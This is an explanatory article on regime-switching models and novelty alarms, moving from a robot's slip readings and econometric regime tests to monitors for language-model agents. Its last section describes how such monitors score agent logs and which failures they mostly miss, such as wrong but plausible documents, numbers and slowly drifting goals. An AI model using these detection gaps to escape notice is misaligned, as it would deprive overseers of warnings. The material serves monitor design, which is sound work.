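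*Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) did test a trained policy in regimes absent from its training. The paper simulates a market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell. A policy trained with balanced buying and selling lost heavily when buyers or sellers dominated the market. A second policy, trained on switching regimes and given signals from a Bayesian filter, made a profit in the same episode. Because its training included those regimes, its success is evidence for broader training. The simulation did not test whether the filter could have stopped the first policy before it lost money.

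## What fails when conditions do not fall into a few discrete regimes?

The regime models in the driving and trading studies had two or three regimes, with exactly one active at any moment. Real environments can also change gradually or in several ways at once, and they may not divide naturally into any particular number of conditions.

### Gradual drift

Suppose that a pipe leaks at the far end of a corridor, so the floor gets steadily wetter over 100 steps. The robot's average slip rises by 0.01 cm per step, from 1 cm to 2 cm. The filter from the earlier example knows only dry floor (1 cm) and wet floor (2 cm), and gives each a 99% chance of continuing at the next step. If every reading equals the average slip at that point, the filter produces these probabilities:

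| Step | Slip | Probability of "wet" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.40 cm | 0.02 |
| 50 | 1.50 cm | 0.06 |
| 55 | 1.55 cm | 0.16 |
| 60 | 1.60 cm | 0.52 |
| 65 | 1.65 cm | 0.93 |
| 70 | 1.70 cm | 0.99 |

The floor changes at a constant rate, but most of the change in the probability happens within 15 steps. That change also comes late, because the readings start to favour "wet" only after step 50, and it takes ten more steps of weak evidence to outweigh the high probability the filter had already given to "dry". Real readings scatter around the average, so the probability would be more jagged and might cross one half several times. A value of 0.52 means that the filter gives "dry" and "wet" nearly equal probability, not that the floor is half wet. The actual floor matches neither regime.

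Surprise is not much help, because its average rises only from 0.73 at either end of the corridor to at most 1.23 in the middle. The result is worse if the slip rises because the robot's soles are wearing out. The filter then ends up assigning almost all probability to "wet" on a dry floor, and the surprise returns to normal.

A monitor that keeps refitting can miss the wear. Suppose that after each step on dry floor it moves its estimate of the mean by a hundredth of the gap between the new reading and the old estimate. The soles add 1 cm of slip in 10,000 steps, or 0.0001 cm per step. The gap stops growing at 0.01 cm, a fiftieth of the standard deviation, because a hundredth of that gap equals the slip added per step. After 20,000 steps the robot slips 3 cm on dry floor, as much as it once did on ice, and every reading still looks ordinary. A sudden change is easier to catch, because the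 estimate needs 69 steps to close half the gap. Engineers can also keep the original mean and raise an alarm when the refitted mean moves too far from it, but they must choose the threshold.

Economists have the same problem with growth. In *Switching Macroeconomic Growth and Volatility*, Doz, Ferrara and Pionnier (2025) estimate that the trend growth of American output has fallen by about one percentage point since the early 2000s. With the Econbrowser parameters, an average expansion quarter lowers the log-odds of recession by 1.43. If growth in expansions averaged one point less, the reduction would be only 0.90, and the filter would signal recessions more readily.

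Their model therefore lets the trend take a small random step each month, while separate regimes govern recessions and volatility. They allow this drift only in GDP, partly to limit the number of unobserved quantities. A monitor built the same way would have to assume how fast harmless drift can be. If the assumed steps are too large, the trend absorbs real deterioration, just as refitting does.

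*Smooth-transition models* describe the path between two conditions directly. For the worn soles, the mean slip could be

(1 − G) × 1 cm + G × 2 cm, with G = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(z − c))).

Here z is a measured quantity, such as the number of steps since engineers last replaced the soles, c is the midpoint of the transition and γ sets its speed. With c = 5,000 and γ = 0.001, the mean slip is 1.12 cm after 3,000 steps, 1.5 cm after 5,000 and 1.88 cm after 7,000. Hamilton points out that choosing z is an important difficulty. G depends only on z, whereas the weights in a regime-switching forecast depend on the whole history of readings. If wear depends on floor roughness and nobody measures it, the curve will be wrong. Estimating γ also requires readings from the middle of the transition. The model still has only two end points, so it doesn't cover wear that raises the mean slip above 2 cm.

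### Combinations of features

A floor can be wet or dry, level or sloping, and bright or dark, in any combination. Twenty independent yes/no features give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 regimes. The transition matrix then has 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 10¹². At one reading per second, a robot would need nearly 35,000 years to make each transition once.

*Factorial Hidden Markov Models* (Ghahramani and Jordan, 1997) replaces the single hidden state with several, one for each feature. Each feature follows its own small Markov chain, and the average reading is a baseline plus the features' effects. With 20 features, the model has 40 transition probabilities, two per feature. It also has 20 effects and a baseline for each signal. If the baseline slip is 1 cm, water adds 1 cm and a slope adds 0.5 cm, the model predicts 2.5 cm of slip on a wet slope, even if the reference data contain no wet slopes.

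They compared this model with an ordinary hidden Markov model on artificial data, using 20 training sequences of 20 readings each. The table shows how many more bits per reading each model needed, on average, than the true model, so lower is better.

| Combined states | Ordinary model, training data | Ordinary model, new data | Factorial model, training data | Factorial model, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
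| 8 | 1.19 | 2.29 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 27 | 0.76 | 9.81 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| 32 | 0.83 | 11.57 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| 243 | −4.80 | 175.35 | 4.23 | 4.49 |

With 243 states, the ordinary model fitted the training data better than the true model did but failed completely on new data. It had more than 58,000 free transition probabilities to estimate from only 400 readings. This test favoured the factorial model because a factorial process generated the data, but the factorial model also did better on the melodies of Bach's chorales. The ordinary model predicted new melodies best with 30 states and overfitted with more than 40, while factorial models with up to 1,000 combined states showed no overfitting. Ghahramani and Jordan acknowledge that neither kind of model is easy to interpret musically. A monitor could still use such a model to compute surprise, but an operator might not know what its hidden features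 mean.

The computation is still heavy because every reading depends on all the features. A large slip could come from water or from a slope, so evidence of one makes the other less likely. The exact method needs roughly 42 million operations per reading for 20 features, and each additional feature more than doubles that. A modern processor can do this once a second, but larger models need approximations.

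The model also assumes that features come and go independently and that their effects add up. Rain violates the first assumption by making floors wet and camera images dark at the same time. A wet slope violates the second if it causes 4 cm of slip when the separate effects of water and slope add up to 2.5 cm. Doz and colleagues avoid the second assumption by giving each of their four combinations of growth and volatility its own mean. But with 20 features, there are 190 possible interactions between pairs.

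If the features' effects are not additive, the surprise at least rises. Failure is harder to detect on a wet slope where the slip is exactly the predicted 2.5 cm, because the readings look familiar, as on polished stone, whether or not the policy can cope. Engineers therefore have to test combinations of features. Testing every pair is feasible, since 20 features form 190 pairs with four settings each, or 760 cases, and one trial covers 190 of them. These tests can still miss a failure that occurs only when three features combine.

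### How many regimes?

Engineers who did not record the conditions must choose the number of regimes from the readings. A likelihood-ratio test is the usual way to compare a small model with a larger one. It compares twice the difference between their log-likelihoods with the chi-squared distribution, which shows how large that value tends to be when the small model is true.

That distribution is wrong here. If there is only one regime, the two means in the larger model are equal, and switching between them does not affect the readings. The transition probabilities then have no true values for the estimates to approach, as Hamilton explains. The fitting procedure can try every pattern of switching and keep the one that best matches the noise. If this search amounted to ten independent tests at the 5% level, it would find a false second regime about 40% of the time.

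Rodriguez Rondon and Dufour (2023), in *Monte Carlo Likelihood Ratio Tests for Markov Switching Models*, obtain the right distribution by simulation:

1. Fit both models to the data and compute the likelihood ratio.
2. Generate many artificial records, say 99, from the smaller model.
3. Fit both models to each record and compute its likelihood ratio.
4. Count the artificial ratios at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 100. The result is the p-value.

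The artificial records depend on the smaller model's parameters, which are uncertain. A stricter version therefore searches over all the parameter values that the smaller model allows and keeps the largest p-value. It is valid for short records as well as long ones. The method can also compare three regimes with five, or handle several signals at once. However, it takes a lot of computation. Fitting two models to each of 99 simulated records, from 50 starting points each time, takes 9,900 fits before any search over parameters.

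The tests favoured three regimes for the growth of American national product from 1951 to 2022. One matches the official recessions. The other two have positive growth but differ in volatility, which fell in the mid-1980s and rose again with the pandemic. Doz and colleagues describe much the same pattern as two features with two values each, so even a valid test of the number of regimes does not settle how to interpret them.

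#### Why a wrong model invents regimes

A quicker method is to score each model by its fit minus a penalty for complexity. With likelihood L, p parameters and T readings, two common scores are

AIC = −2 ln L + 2p and BIC = −2 ln L + p ln T.

The model with the lowest score is chosen. BIC's usual justification relies on the same conditions that fail for the likelihood-ratio test, but BIC works well in simulations if the rest of the model is correct. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when the rest of the model is wrong. They simulated an animal with two behaviours, resting and travelling, and fitted models with two to five states to its step lengths. In seven cases they broke one of the model's assumptions. Each case had 100 records of 5,000 readings.

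| What the fitted model left out | AIC chose too many states | BIC chose too many states |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors in 0.5% of readings | 100% | 70% |
| A heavy tail in one state's distribution | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour that depends on the time of day | 100% | 86% |
| Differences between individual animals | 97% | 21% |
| A typical duration for one state | 100% | 100% |
| A lower chance of switching again right after a switch | 100% | 98% |
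| Correlation between readings within a state | 100% | 95% |
| Nothing (the model was correct) | 63% | 0% |

The extra states compensate for whatever the model left out. For example, two simple distributions together can approximate a heavy-tailed one, and a state that mixes two distributions is mathematically the same as two states with suitable transition probabilities.

More data makes it more likely that BIC will select extra states that only compensate for a flaw in the model. Going from two states to three adds six parameters in these models. With 5,000 readings, the third state improves BIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 26, or 0.005 per reading. With 50,000 readings, 0.0007 per reading is enough. The gain in log-likelihood from compensating for a flaw grows in proportion to the number of readings, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number.

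Other scores are less prone to some of these flaws. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) simulated data with three true states and some outliers. AIC and BIC chose four states in all 100 trials, while the paper's penalised method always chose three. Pohle and colleagues found that a score called ICL, which favours clearly separated states, avoided most of the errors in their table. But ICL can miss real states whose readings overlap, as they do on dry and wet floor.

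An extra regime matters less if the monitor uses only surprise, since Pohle and colleagues note that a model with too many states may forecast better. But the extra regime can still hide danger. If the model has a separate regime for stumbles, with a mean slip near 3 cm, slipping on ice also fits that regime, and only its unusual length distinguishes it from a stumble.

### Rare switches and long memory

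Some series have no regimes but still wander far from their average for long periods. In a series with *long memory*, the correlation between readings τ steps apart falls slowly, in proportion to a power of τ such as τ^(−0.2). With that power, the correlation falls only by a factor of 2.5 between 10 and 1,000 steps, compared with a factor of nearly 500 million in a two-regime model where each regime has a 0.99 probability of continuing at each step.

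The difference almost disappears when switches are rare. With staying probabilities of 0.999, the same correlation falls by a factor of only about seven. Diebold and Inoue proved in *Long Memory and Regime Switching* (2001) that the two kinds of series are easily confused when only a little switching occurs. An earlier draft, *Long Memory and Structural Change* (1999), reports simulations of two-regime series with 5,000 readings each. When both staying probabilities were 0.999, giving about five switches per series, a standard test with a nominal error rate of 5% found long memory in 99% of the series. At 0.95, with about 250 switches, it found long memory in 14%.

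Conversely, methods that look for breaks tend to find them in series that only have long memory. Diebold and Inoue doubt that it is useful to call one description true and the other spurious, and suggest that long memory may be a convenient shorthand for prediction. The choice matters more for a novelty alarm. A two-regime model implies that slip will always return to 1 cm or 2 cm. With long memory, slip can settle at 2.7 cm for an hour in familiar surroundings, and a monitor built on the two-regime model would raise a false alarm.

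In *How to Forecast Long-Run Volatility* (2004), Calvet and Fisher keep regimes and still reproduce this behaviour by modelling exchange-rate volatility as the product of several components, each either high or low. Some components change almost daily and others only once in several years. Ten components give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regimes, but the model has only four parameters: the overall volatility, the size of the high and low values, the switching rate of the fastest component, and the ratio between the rates of successive components. The slow components imitate long memory, and the fast ones produce outliers. The model forecast exchange-rate volatility better than three standard models, including one with regimes and one with long memory, with considerable gains at horizons of 10 to 50 days.

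The model needs few parameters only because it assumes that all components have equally large effects and that their switching rates follow a fixed ratio. These assumptions work for exchange rates, but water and a slight slope are unlikely to affect a robot's slip equally. An error in one shared parameter would distort all 1,024 regimes. The regimes also do not correspond to recognisable conditions, so an operator could not use them to choose a gait.

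### Checking the reference data

A filter can assign confident regime probabilities even when the regimes are not real. In the leaking corridor, it gave one floor or the other a probability above 90% at 88 of the 100 steps. A better check than confidence is to look for trends within each stretch that the filter assigns to a single regime. If the regimes are real, the two halves of a stretch should agree apart from noise, and so should separate visits to the same regime. In the corridor, the filter would label the first 59 steps "dry", but the average slip rose from 1.16 cm in the first half of that stretch to 1.45 cm in the second. With ordinary noise, that gap is more than twice its standard error.

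Engineers can also check the filter's forecasts. For each observed slip, they can reuse the value suggested earlier for the martingale, which is the probability the filter gave to a slip at least that large. These values should be independent and uniform if the model fits. Too many values near 0 or 1 suggest that a regime's distribution has the wrong shape. Correlated values suggest drift, a daily cycle or some other missing dependence.

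Pohle and colleagues applied this check to 25,103 hourly positions of a muskox in Greenland. Models with three or more states fitted the distribution of step lengths reasonably well, but even the five-state model left a daily pattern in the errors. The remedy for that pattern is to include the time of day in the model rather than add a sixth state. The five-state model scored better on AIC and BIC than models with fewer states, but two of its states had average steps of 3.4 and 10.8 metres. The collar's error was about 10 metres, so the distinction between those two states may reflect only measurement error.

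The number of regimes should also stop growing as the recording gets longer, unless the robot has visited new places. If the model with the lowest BIC has two regimes for one day of walking, four for a week and seven for a month on the same floors, the extra regimes are probably patches. Pohle and colleagues advise starting with the numbers of regimes that experts find plausible, inspecting what each added regime represents, and reporting several models if no single one is clearly better supported.

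All these checks work poorly on a recording with only a handful of switches, because there are too few separate visits to each regime to compare. Economists have to wait for another recession, but the robot's engineers can collect more switches by walking it between dry and wet floor a hundred times. They could use that recording to tell whether the two floors form distinct regimes, but not to estimate how often the robot changes floors in normal use.

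## What fails when the switching between regimes is unknown or depends on the agent?

The engineers cannot learn how often the robot will meet ice by walking it between dry and wet floor a hundred times. If p is the chance of stepping onto ice at each step, the chance of taking 10,000 steps without meeting any is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. So if the robot takes 10,000 steps without meeting ice, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about three in 10,000.

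Even this bound assumes that every step is an independent chance to meet ice. If the steps came from 20 walks, and the day's weather determined whether a walk included ice, the engineers would have only 20 independent trials. The same calculation would then give an upper bound of 14% on the share of walks with ice.

The record also contains no information about how long each stretch of ice would last. It fits stretches of 10 steps and stretches of 10,000 steps equally well, but with three stretches per 10,000 steps on other floors, the robot would spend 0.3% of its time on ice in the first case and 75% in the second.

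The comparison of thresholds showed that an alarm can still work with a tenfold error in the rate at which ice begins. But the expected number of falls depends directly on how much time the robot spends on ice.

### The future mix of regimes

The mix matters even when every regime is known. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies a model that makes predictions in a calm regime and a crisis regime. Let R₀ and R₁ be its error rates in the two regimes, π the share of crisis in the training data and q the share in deployment. Then

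deployment error − error under the training mix = (q − π)(R₁ − R₀).

Suppose the robot falls once per 10,000 steps on dry floor and ten times per 10,000 steps on wet floor. In training, where 20% of its steps are on wet floor, it falls 2.8 times per 10,000 steps. In a rainy month, when 50% are on wet floor, it falls 5.5 times per 10,000 steps, although it walks as well as before on each floor. The increase of 2.7 equals the increase in the share of steps on wet floor, 0.3, times the difference between the two fall rates, 9.

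Poudel proves a lower bound on error for a model whose training data contain no crisis. Suppose two worlds are identical in calm times, but crises bring a situation that never occurs in calm times, and the right answer to it in one world is wrong in the other. A learner with only calm data cannot tell which world it is in, so in at least one of them it must get that situation wrong at least half the time. If the situation makes up 40% of crisis readings and a crisis has a 1% chance of starting at the next step, the extra error at that step is at least 0.01 × 0.4 × ½ = 0.2%, however much calm data the learner has.

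The bound applies to a learner that has to answer. A monitor could stop the agent instead of guessing, because the situation has probability zero in the training data and can therefore be recognised as new.

Poudel tested the formula on daily prices of ten share indices from 2000 to 2025, using a two-regime hidden Markov model to label each day as calm or crisis. He trained five kinds of classifier on eight years of data to predict whether the index would rise or fall the next day, then tested them on the following two years. This gave 84 test windows across the indices. For each window, Poudel computed a penalty by multiplying the difference in the share of crisis days between training and deployment by a measure of how easily a classifier could separate the two regimes.

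| Crisis share used for the deployment period | Rank correlation of the penalty with the gap in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The true share, known only afterwards | 0.729 | 0.635 to 0.801 |
| An estimate from the training data | 0.084 | −0.097 to 0.272 |

The higher correlation is partly built into the calculation. Poudel computed the gap by weighting the deployment window's error rates for calm and crisis days by the training and deployment mixes of those days, rather than by measuring the drop from training to deployment. The gap therefore contains the same difference in crisis share as the penalty. The penalty's other factor, the separation score, hardly varied, with a mean of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a standard deviation of 0.02. The high score is unsurprising because the hidden Markov model used volatility to label the days and the classifier's inputs included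 volatility.

The lower correlation also needs careful interpretation, because the estimate from the training data was the chance that a crisis day follows a calm day, but the deployment windows lasted two years. If a crisis starts on 1% of calm days and ends on 4% of crisis days, 20% of days are crisis days in the long run. The estimate would be 1%, and the penalty would predict a large mismatch even if the next two years had the same mix of calm and crisis days as the training data.

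The forecast would also have failed if it had used the long-run share. If the switching probabilities stay constant, the best guess for the next two years is roughly the share already seen in training, so the predicted mismatch is near zero in every window. Actual mismatches come from the chance timing of crises or from changes in the switching itself, and a training record contains little information about either. An operator can still use the formula to calculate how many falls to expect in a winter when the floor is wet 50% or 80% of the time.

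### Rough switching rates often suffice for known regimes

A monitor that only has to identify the current regime needs much less. *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching* (Pambukyan and Nersisyan, 2026) analyses a simpler method than the Hamilton filter. It averages the last m readings and picks the regime whose mean is closest to that average. A longer window averages out more noise but is more likely to include readings from before a switch.

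They prove that, with two regimes, a switch inside the window causes an error exactly half the time, averaged over its possible positions and both directions. Take a window of 14 readings in which the oldest nine come from dry floor and the newest five from wet floor. Its mirror image has five old readings from wet floor and nine new ones from dry floor. Both windows contain the same mixture, so their averages have the same distribution and the method is equally likely to output "wet" for each. But "wet" is right only for the first window, so the two error probabilities add up to one. Every window with one switch has such a mirror image, so the average error probability is one half.

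If s is the chance of a switch at each step and P(m) is the error rate for windows without a switch, the total error rate is therefore at most

P(m) + s(m − 1)/2.

Suppose that the regimes switch once in 100 steps on average and that their means are one standard deviation apart. With normally distributed readings, P(m) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √m/2:

| Window | Error from noise | Error from switches | Upper bound on error |
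|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 30.9% | 0% | 30.9% |
| 5 readings | 13.2% | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| 14 readings | 3.1% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 30 readings | 0.3% | 14.5% | 14.8% |

The bound is lowest at 13 or 14 readings, which are practically tied. In simulations with a window of 14, the actual error was 8.7%. The robot's readings on dry and wet floors are two standard deviations apart, so it needs only about six readings and the error is at most 3.2%.

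In the first example, an engineer who assumed half the true switching rate would choose a window of 18 readings, and one who assumed twice the true rate would choose 9. The error bounds for these windows are 10.2% and 10.7%, only slightly worse than 9.6%. Over a wide range of cases, Pambukyan and Nersisyan found that halving the assumed rate raised the actual error by at most a tenth and doubling it by at most a quarter. A rate estimated from only 25 switches has a standard error of about 20%, so it is easily accurate enough for choosing the window.

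The pattern of switching matters little as well. The bound holds for any stationary pattern with the given average rate, provided that the readings are independent once the regimes are known and that one regime's readings tend to be higher. In the same simulations, the window's error was 9.2% when regimes had regular lengths and 7.3% when very short and very long ones alternated at random. The window still made about 1.2 to 1.3 times as many errors as the Hamilton filter, even though the filter's assumption about regime lengths was wrong in both cases. The window's advantage is that its guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption.

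A third regime makes the method worse. If ice were a known regime with a mean slip of 3 cm, a window with equal numbers of readings from dry floor and ice would average 2 cm, and the method would classify it as wet. When the means are equally spaced and a switch skips the middle regime, the method misclassifies about three quarters of the windows that contain the switch, instead of half. A filter handles such a jump much better, because a single reading typical of ice is very improbable on dry floor.

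All these results concern a closed set of regimes with known means. They also require what Pambukyan and Nersisyan call an *autonomous* environment, in which the next regime depends on the current one but not on the readings.

### When the agent moves the regime

Standard models of acting agents make a similar assumption. Choi, Yeung and Zhang (1999) introduced the *hidden-mode Markov decision process* in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. Its environment has a small number of hidden modes, each with its own transition function and rewards. The modes follow a Markov chain that the agent's actions do not affect.

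*Regime Switching Bandits* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumption for a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. A hidden regime, which the agent cannot control, sets the rewards of all the options. During separate exploration phases the agent chooses at random, so the algorithm can treat the record as an ordinary hidden Markov model and estimate the regimes and how they switch. Between these phases the agent uses the estimates to earn rewards. The estimates still apply because the regimes switch in the same way whatever the agent does. If actions affected the regime, random choices would produce different switching from the agent's normal behaviour. Zhou and colleagues also assume that any regime can follow any other at the next step, which excludes irreversible changes.

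A delivery robot that chooses its own route breaks the assumption that regimes switch independently of the agent, since taking the lobby on a rainy day puts it on wet floor. An agent that retries after each failure spends the most time in the conditions it handles worst. Opponents can also adapt, as when other traders notice patterns in a policy's trades and start to exploit them. Padakandla points out that when several agents learn together, the environment each one faces depends on what all of them do.

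Suppose the robot turns back onto dry carpet whenever its foot slips more than 2.5 cm, which happens on 16% of steps on wet floor. After any other wet step, there is a 1% chance that the wet floor ends anyway. So the robot leaves wet floor on 16.7% of wet steps, and a wet stretch lasts six steps on average. The engineers count the crossings in the reference data and correctly set the probability of staying on wet floor to 0.83.

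After a slip of 2.8 cm, the filter assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the floor being wet and 83% to the next step being wet too. But the robot has turned back, so the next step is certain to be dry. After an ordinary slip of 2 cm, the filter again gives about an 83% chance of another wet step, but the true chance is 99%. The transition probability is right on average but wrong at every step. The first carpet reading of 1 cm has a surprise of about 1.5, compared with 0.23 under a model that included the turn. A surprise of 1.5 is too small to cause an alarm by itself, and two ordinary carpet readings bring the probability of "wet" below 10%.

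Updating the policy does more damage. Suppose the new version no longer turns back, but its risk of falling on each floor stays the same. Wet stretches now last 100 steps instead of six. If the robot still enters wet floor on 1% of dry steps, its share of time on wet floor rises from about 6% to 50%. With the fall rates used earlier, its falls rise from 1.5 to 5.5 per 10,000 steps. The building has not changed, and nothing would trigger a novelty alarm because both floors are familiar.

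The bound on how often the robot encounters ice has the same problem. If the robot took its 10,000 steps indoors because the old policy avoided the courtyard, the bound of three in 10,000 applies only to that policy. An updated policy that takes a shortcut through the courtyard could lead the robot onto ice every winter morning.

### Making the switching part of the model

The simplest econometric reply is to let the transition probabilities vary with something in the log. Song and Woźniak give the usual logistic form. With two regimes, it makes the chance of leaving the current one

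1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bv))),

where v is a variable observed before the step. In the example, let v be 1 if the last slip exceeded 2.5 cm and 0 otherwise. With a = −4.6 and b = 9.2, the chance of leaving wet floor is 1% after an ordinary slip and 99% after a large one. The rest of the filter stays the same. The variable could also be the planned route, the weather or the time already spent in the regime.

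Song and Woźniak add that such models often give much the same regime probabilities as the simple model. This fits the half-window result, since rough switching rates are usually enough to identify the current regime. The models are more likely to help with forecasting, because they can estimate how much wet floor a planned route will cross.

Sometimes the log omits something that affects both the reading and the switch between regimes. A hurried turn, for example, might make a foot slip further and carry the robot onto wet tiles in the same step. If nobody recorded the hurry, the noise in the reading is correlated with the switch, and economists call the switching *endogenous*. *Estimation of Markov Regime-Switching Regression Models with Endogenous Switching* (Kim, Piger and Startz, 2003 working paper; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2008) adds this correlation to Hamilton's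 model. The system is in regime 1 if a hidden variable ηₜ lies below a threshold, and in regime 2 otherwise. The threshold depends on the previous regime and on any logged variables. Both ηₜ and the noise in the reading are normally distributed, with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, this is the ordinary model, so testing for endogenous switching means testing whether ρ is zero.

The filter needs only a small change. Knowing that a switch has just happened provides information about the noise, so the density of a reading is no longer normal and depends on the previous regime as well as the current one.

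Kim and colleagues simulated series in which the regimes' constants were 1 and −1. The correlation ρ between the noise and the regime was 0.9, and each regime had a 70% chance of continuing. By their formula, the noise shifts the average readings in the two regimes to about 0.79 and −0.58. An ordinary model treats these averages as the constants. Its estimates were just as far off with 500 readings as with 200, so more data does not help. The model that included ρ recovered values close to the true ones. Kim and colleagues also found strong evidence that ρ was not zero in American share returns.

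This bias is less serious for a monitor attached to a fixed policy, because the monitor's readings in that regime will average 0.79 as long as the policy keeps producing the same correlation. The error matters when engineers want to know the effect of the floor itself, for example to predict the readings after an update.

The timing of the link also matters. Kim and colleagues connect the noise in a reading to the regime at the same step, which suits the hurried turn. Song and Woźniak prefer a 2017 model by Chang, Choi and Park, in which the noise affects the regime at the next step. This is a better match for a robot that slips and then turns back.

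To use either reply, engineers would need more in the agent's logs than the monitored signal:

- the agent's location, planned route and chosen action, recorded before the reading that follows;
- every retry, and every stop that the monitor itself caused;
- the version of the policy, with enough switches under each version to estimate its rates separately;
- the true regime wherever somebody can record it, at least for a sample of steps;
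- something that influences the switching but is unrelated to the noise in the readings.

The log should include the monitor's stops because they cut regimes short. If the robot always halts after five steps on ice, fitting a model to a log without those stops would give an estimate that ice lasts five steps.

The last item is the hardest to supply. Kim and colleagues explained in the first version of their paper that separating the effect of a regime from the noise that comes with it requires such a variable. The previous regime can serve if it is unrelated to the noise. A delivery address chosen by an outside dispatcher might also work, since it sends the robot across different floors for reasons unrelated to its last slip. Engineers can also create such a variable by choosing some routes at random from those that are safe to walk. They cannot estimate a coefficient for the chance of reaching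 ice from a log in which the robot never reached it.

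## Does the approach carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program built around a model trained to continue text. The model reads a request and writes either an answer or a call to a tool, such as a database search. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. Suppose the company that owns the delivery robot also uses such an agent for refunds. The agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, works out the amount and issues the payment. The company wants a warning when the agent's surroundings change, as it does when the robot steps onto ice.

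### What is different about these agents

The robot's sensors measure the same few quantities at every step, but the refund agent reads text of any length. Its next tool result may be a document unlike any in the reference data. Engineers have to turn this text into numbers before they can fit a monitor to it.

Familiarity is also harder to define for a language-model agent. The robot's engineers know that it trained on dry and wet floors, but the refund company probably rents a model whose training data it cannot inspect. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), points out that broad training makes many new tasks less unfamiliar to a language model, and that a model can look robust only because a benchmark resembles its training data. The company therefore uses recordings of runs in which the agent did its job as its reference data. An alarm means that the present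 run differs from those recordings, whether or not the training data covered the situation.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) sorts changes into four kinds: changes to the requests, to the tools, to the results the tools return, and to all three together in a new domain. For the refund agent, customers might start writing in Polish, a field in the payment tool might get a new name, the order database might start returning errors, or the company might add insurance claims to the agent's work. A change at one step affects later steps because the model chooses each action based on text that includes earlier tool results.

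Every customer's complaint is different, so an alarm for each unfamiliar request would be as useless as an alarm at every crossing between dry and wet floor. The monitor has to raise an alarm when the payment tool breaks but not when a complaint is new, even though the agent receives both as text.

Many tasks are also short. A refund might take six steps, and CUSUM needs about five readings even for ice. Other agents, such as coding agents, can take tens or hundreds of steps, which gives a monitor more time.

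### Turning a log into readings

An agent's log contains the model's messages, its tool calls and the results. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, turns each step of the log into 43 numbers of three kinds:

- *The text.* An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Dubey's embedding has 32 numbers and needs no language model. It breaks the text into overlapping groups of three characters ("refund" gives "ref", "efu", "fun" and "und") and uses a fixed formula to assign each group to one of the 32 positions.
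- *Token uncertainty.* A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Four numbers summarise the surprise of the tokens it chose in a step.
- *The action.* Seven numbers record which kind of action the agent took, how long it took, how long the output was and whether there was an error.

This embedding is sensitive to changes in wording or format but barely to changes in meaning. "Refund of 40 dollars" and "refund of 400 dollars" share nearly all their three-character sequences, so a monitor that uses only the embedding would probably miss the difference.

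Removing token uncertainty left Dubey's AUROC unchanged to three decimal places in four sets of runs. This is convenient because providers of closed models may not reveal token probabilities.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only what an outsider can observe. One set of 31 features counts events such as repeated actions, loops and errors. Another set measures how much the agent's answers disagree when it is asked ten times, at the same point, what it intends to do, which action it would take and what it expects to happen.

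In one run, an agent had to set a due date in January 2030. It clicked "Previous Month" twice, and the repetition raised the count-based risk estimate to 0.82. Two steps later, the ten answers named seven different buttons or fields to click, and the disagreement-based estimate jumped to 0.96. The counts did better overall when used alone, and they need no extra queries.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces the log much further, to one symbol per message, such as "search", "edit" or "execute". The resulting sequence is easy to model but omits everything the agent read or wrote.

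### A monitor fitted to healthy runs

Dubey's monitor follows much the same recipe as the robot's. It learns from successful runs only, then accumulates prediction errors:

1. A network with a fading memory of earlier steps predicts the next step's numbers. Its internal connections are random and fixed, so fitting it means solving one least-squares problem, which takes 1.7 seconds.
2. The monitor divides each prediction error by its usual size on healthy runs, squares it and keeps the largest value. It averages this value over several such networks and standardises it to give a score z.
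3. It updates a running total, S = max(0, S + z − κ), where κ is a fixed allowance.
4. Text, token uncertainty and actions each have their own total. The alarm sounds when the largest passes a threshold, normally one that 5% of healthy validation runs would exceed.

This is a CUSUM on prediction error, not a hidden Markov model, so it has no regimes and computes no regime probabilities. The tests also concern failures rather than unfamiliar environments as such, and Dubey caused most of the failures on purpose at a known step. Some of the failures do resemble a change in the environment, such as a search tool that starts returning the wrong documents.

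The collection contains 2,823 agent runs in 25 data sets, 770 of them with real tools. The agents used three small open models and one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Detection depended heavily on the kind of failure:

| Failure introduced | Share caught, by data set |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors that lead to more errors | 17–100% |
| An abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five data sets |
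| Garbled tool results | 5–50% |
| The wrong document | 0–20% |

Loops and tool errors change how an agent behaves, but a wrong document may not. For example, an agent may read the wrong refund policy, calculate an amount and pay it in the usual number of steps. Dubey added nine features that compare tool results with the query and look for damaged text. In one version, they raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58% over 313 runs without losing any earlier detections. The monitor still missed wrong but plausible numbers and goals that drifted slowly.

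#### Time after the error

Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler score that has no memory and measures only how unusual the current step is. The advantage of memory grew with the number of steps left after the failure began:

| Steps left after the failure began | Extra failures caught by the monitor with memory |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 points |
| 9 or more | 40 points |

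On some data sets with short runs, a memoryless score was better, with an AUROC of 0.848 against 0.777 in one case.

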